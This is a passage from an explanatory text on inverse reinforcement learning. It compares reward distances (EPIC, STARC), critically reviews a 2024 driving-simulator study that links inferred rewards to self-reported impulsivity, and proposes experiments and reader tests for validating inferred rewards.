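|---|---|---|---|
| Street, arriving home | Yes | +1 | −1 |
| Towards the park, arriving at the gate | Yes | −1 | +1 |
| Street, arriving at the gate | No | +10 | +10 |
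| Towards the park, arriving home | No | −10 | −10 |

Reward 1 favours the street and reward 2 favours the park. Because the two rewards match on events that never happen, their correlation is still 0.98 and their EPIC distance is only 0.10.

STARC distances remove shaping using the environment's transition probabilities, so impossible transitions have no influence. They then rescale both rewards to the same size and measure the difference between them. By this measure, the two rewards in the table are exact opposites.

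A STARC distance of this kind applies only to the environment it was computed for. On the commuter's old streets, the original reward and the one with zero anchors are at distance 0. On her new streets, they favour opposite choices at A, one the short way home and the other the street. The analyst should therefore calculate the distance for the environment where the reward will be used. Rewards that differ only in scale are at distance 0 under both EPIC and STARC, so the analyst has to check separately how consistently the person chooses.

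### Impulsivity on a simulated highway

Distances are easy to apply in simulations, where the true reward is available. With real people, researchers need other evidence about what someone wants. In the walking study, that evidence came from the instructions, which told people which objects mattered. *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2024) used a questionnaire instead.

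The participants were 47 students aged 18 to 33 at Seoul National University. They completed the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, a standard questionnaire, and two traditional laboratory tasks. In delay discounting, people choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. In the go/no-go task, they press a key for some signals and hold back for others.

The main task was the simulated highway drive whose data Kim and colleagues later reused. The students tried to drive as fast as possible without hitting other cars. If they crashed, they lost 200 points and the drive ended. Otherwise, it ended after 60 seconds, when the fuel ran out.

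| Measure | Correlation with self-reported impulsivity | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average driving score | −0.46 | 28.4 |
| Number of overtakes | −0.35 | 2.96 |
| Number of crashes | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Average speed | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Average distance from the car ahead | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Delay discounting | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Go/no-go errors | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if a correlation exists than if it doesn't. More impulsive students had lower driving scores. The score was fairly stable, with a reliability of 0.72 between the two halves of the task. The two laboratory tasks were almost unrelated to the questionnaire.

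These results do not depend on IRL. Driving score is a simple measure of performance, so the finding that a realistic task reflects self-reported impulsivity better than traditional tasks would hold even if every inferred reward were wrong. The finding is useful, but its size is uncertain with 47 participants. The correlation of −0.46 has a 95% interval of about −0.66 to −0.20. The interval for delay discounting is −0.28 to 0.30, so a modest relationship is still possible. A direct comparison of the correlations gave a Bayes factor of 3.53, which is only moderate evidence that they differ.

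### The inferred driving rewards

Lee and colleagues used the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues to fit a separate neural-network reward to each driver. Each network took 11 features as input, including the driver's speed and the distances to other cars. To make the reward readable, they averaged it over every input except speed and the distance from the car ahead. Rewards were highest at low to moderate speeds and short to moderate distances, and very low at top speed directly behind another car.

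This map makes sense as a description of safe driving, but it doesn't match the scoring rule. The task gave 16 points per second at a speed of 40 and 144 at the top speed of 120, whereas the inferred reward tended to fall as speed rose. We can't tell from the map alone whether the drivers cared more about avoiding crashes than about points, or whether the network moved the loss from a later crash into the reward for driving fast now, as potential shaping would.

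The researchers also report that the model predicted actions with an average accuracy of 64%, against a chance level of 20%. If they averaged the accuracies for the five types of action, 20% is a fair baseline. If 64% is instead the share of all steps predicted correctly, always predicting "no action" would do better, because Kim and colleagues later counted the same data and found that the drivers took no action in about 78% of steps.

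To relate the rewards to impulsivity, Lee and colleagues divided the map into an 11 by 11 grid. In four of the 121 cells, more impulsive students had higher rewards, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.39. Some of these cells represented top speed close to another car, and others represented fairly slow driving with a long gap ahead, which also earns few points.

They then examined the reward just before and after important events. They expected impulsive people to find risky overtaking rewarding, so they separated *active* overtaking, which happened within one second after a lane change, from *passive* overtaking, which involved no lane change. The reward around passive overtaking had no relationship with impulsivity at any moment. More impulsive students had higher rewards between 1.8 and 1.2 seconds before active overtaking, with a correlation of 0.46 for the average over that period. This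 is the study's best evidence that the inferred reward reflects something about the person, because the relationship appeared only for the type of overtaking where the hypothesis predicted it.

The evidence from crashes is less clear. When drivers crashed while slowing down, the reward at that moment had a correlation of 0.38 with impulsivity. Lee and colleagues conclude that impulsive people disliked having to slow down, but a positive correlation would ordinarily mean a higher reward for them. Deceleration was also the only action the model didn't predict much better than chance.

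All these results come from a set of 196 correlations, 121 for the cells of the grid and 75 for moments in time across the two kinds of overtaking and three kinds of crash. Ten passed the researchers' threshold, a Bayes factor above 3. If there were no real relationships and the tests were independent, about three would pass by chance. Neighbouring cells and moments are far from independent, so chance findings would also tend to cluster. The researchers had not preregistered the study (published their analysis plan in advance), and they had seen which moments correlated before they chose the period from 1.8 to 1.2 seconds.

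This choice also affects the study's most impressive figure, a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual questionnaire scores in test data. That prediction came from a regression using three reward measures, whereas one using five performance measures reached 0.48. However, Lee and colleagues had selected the reward measures because they correlated with the questionnaire among all 47 students, including those later used for testing, so the test was not independent. A fair test would select the measures again within each training set, or apply the same three measures to new drivers. Without such a test, the comparison gives little reason to believe that inferred rewards predict impulsivity better than the driving score does.

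Even a correlation that held in new drivers would not show that impulsive people want different things. They may have the same reward as other people but plan differently, and standard adversarial IRL would attribute the difference to the reward. Kim and colleagues found that motor impulsivity was related to planning depth in the same 47 drivers. They explain the same data differently, so their study is not an independent replication.

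Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the inferred rewards match what drivers experience, and suggest comparing the rewards with brain activity. Lee, Oh and Ahn (2024), in *Inverse reinforcement learning captures value representations in the reward circuit*, began this comparison by scanning ten people while they did the highway task. Brain activity could provide evidence independent of questionnaires, but brain regions that respond to immediate reward may also respond to expected future value, so an analyst would still have to separate the two.

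### Changing one component

An experiment can test a weight more directly than a questionnaire can. Suppose a diversion adds two minutes to the path through the park and changes nothing else. If the weight is −0.5 per minute, the log odds of going through should fall from 2 to 1, so the commuter should go through on 73.1% of her visits to the gate instead of 88.1%. If the share fell to 50% instead, the log odds would have dropped by 2, suggesting a weight of −1 per minute.

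The same diversion also tests the assumption about how the commuter plans. An analyst who believes that she considers only the next leg has fitted her walks with a weight of −0.19 per minute, and predicts that she will still go through on 83.5% of her visits.

| | Before the diversion | Plans all the way home | Considers only the next leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the gate | 75.5% | 57.8% | 75.5% |
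| Goes through the park | 88.1% | 73.1% | 83.5% |

The analyst should tell her about the diversion in advance, so that a mistaken belief about the path doesn't affect her choices. Introducing the diversion on randomly chosen evenings would help separate its effects from those of the weather or the season. The diversion must also leave the greenery and the quiet unchanged, or the experiment will test several components at once.

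Such experiments need a fair amount of data. With 100 visits to the gate before the diversion and 100 after it, the estimated change in log odds would have a standard error of about 0.38. If the true change is −1, a typical 95% interval would run from −1.75 to −0.25. This is enough to show that she dislikes the extra time but not to measure the weight precisely. A longer diversion would give a more precise estimate if each additional minute has the same effect.

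### Asking readers to use the reward

A reward can pass all these tests and still be misread. In a driving simulation study, average speed and average distance to the car ahead each had a correlation of only 0.08 with impulsivity. Yet the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Driving Simulation and AI Deepen Insights into Impulsivity*, reported that more impulsive participants drove faster and closer to the car ahead. The summary apparently treated a high reward for fast, close driving as a description of how people drove.

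A researcher can test for this kind of misunderstanding by giving readers the reward and asking them to predict behaviour in a new situation. Suppose a new path from the park gate leads home in six minutes but has no greenery. From the commuter's weights, a reader can calculate that the new path is worth −3, compared with −2 for going through the park and −4 for going around, and should predict that she will still go through the park most often. A reader who looks only at walking times would predict that she will take the new path.

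The researcher can compare readers' answers with the model's predictions to measure how well readers understand the reward. Agreement with the commuter's later choices also depends on whether the reward is true. Readers may answer from common sense without using the weights. To check this, the researcher can give another group a reward with an unusual preference, such as a dislike of greenery. If both groups make the same predictions, they are probably not using the reward.

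Another test is to plant a fault and ask readers to find it. For example, the researcher could change the weight on time from −0.5 to +0.5 and give readers the altered reward and a sample of the commuter's choices. Other readers should receive the correct reward, because people who expect a fault may report one anyway. If 80% of readers report a fault in the altered reward and 70% report one in the correct reward, readers can barely tell the two apart.

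The fault has to affect something the readers can check. If the researcher altered the reward by potential shaping, even careful readers would find no fault when comparing its predictions with the commuter's record on her usual streets. To give them a fair chance, the researcher would also have to include the commuter's choices after the move.
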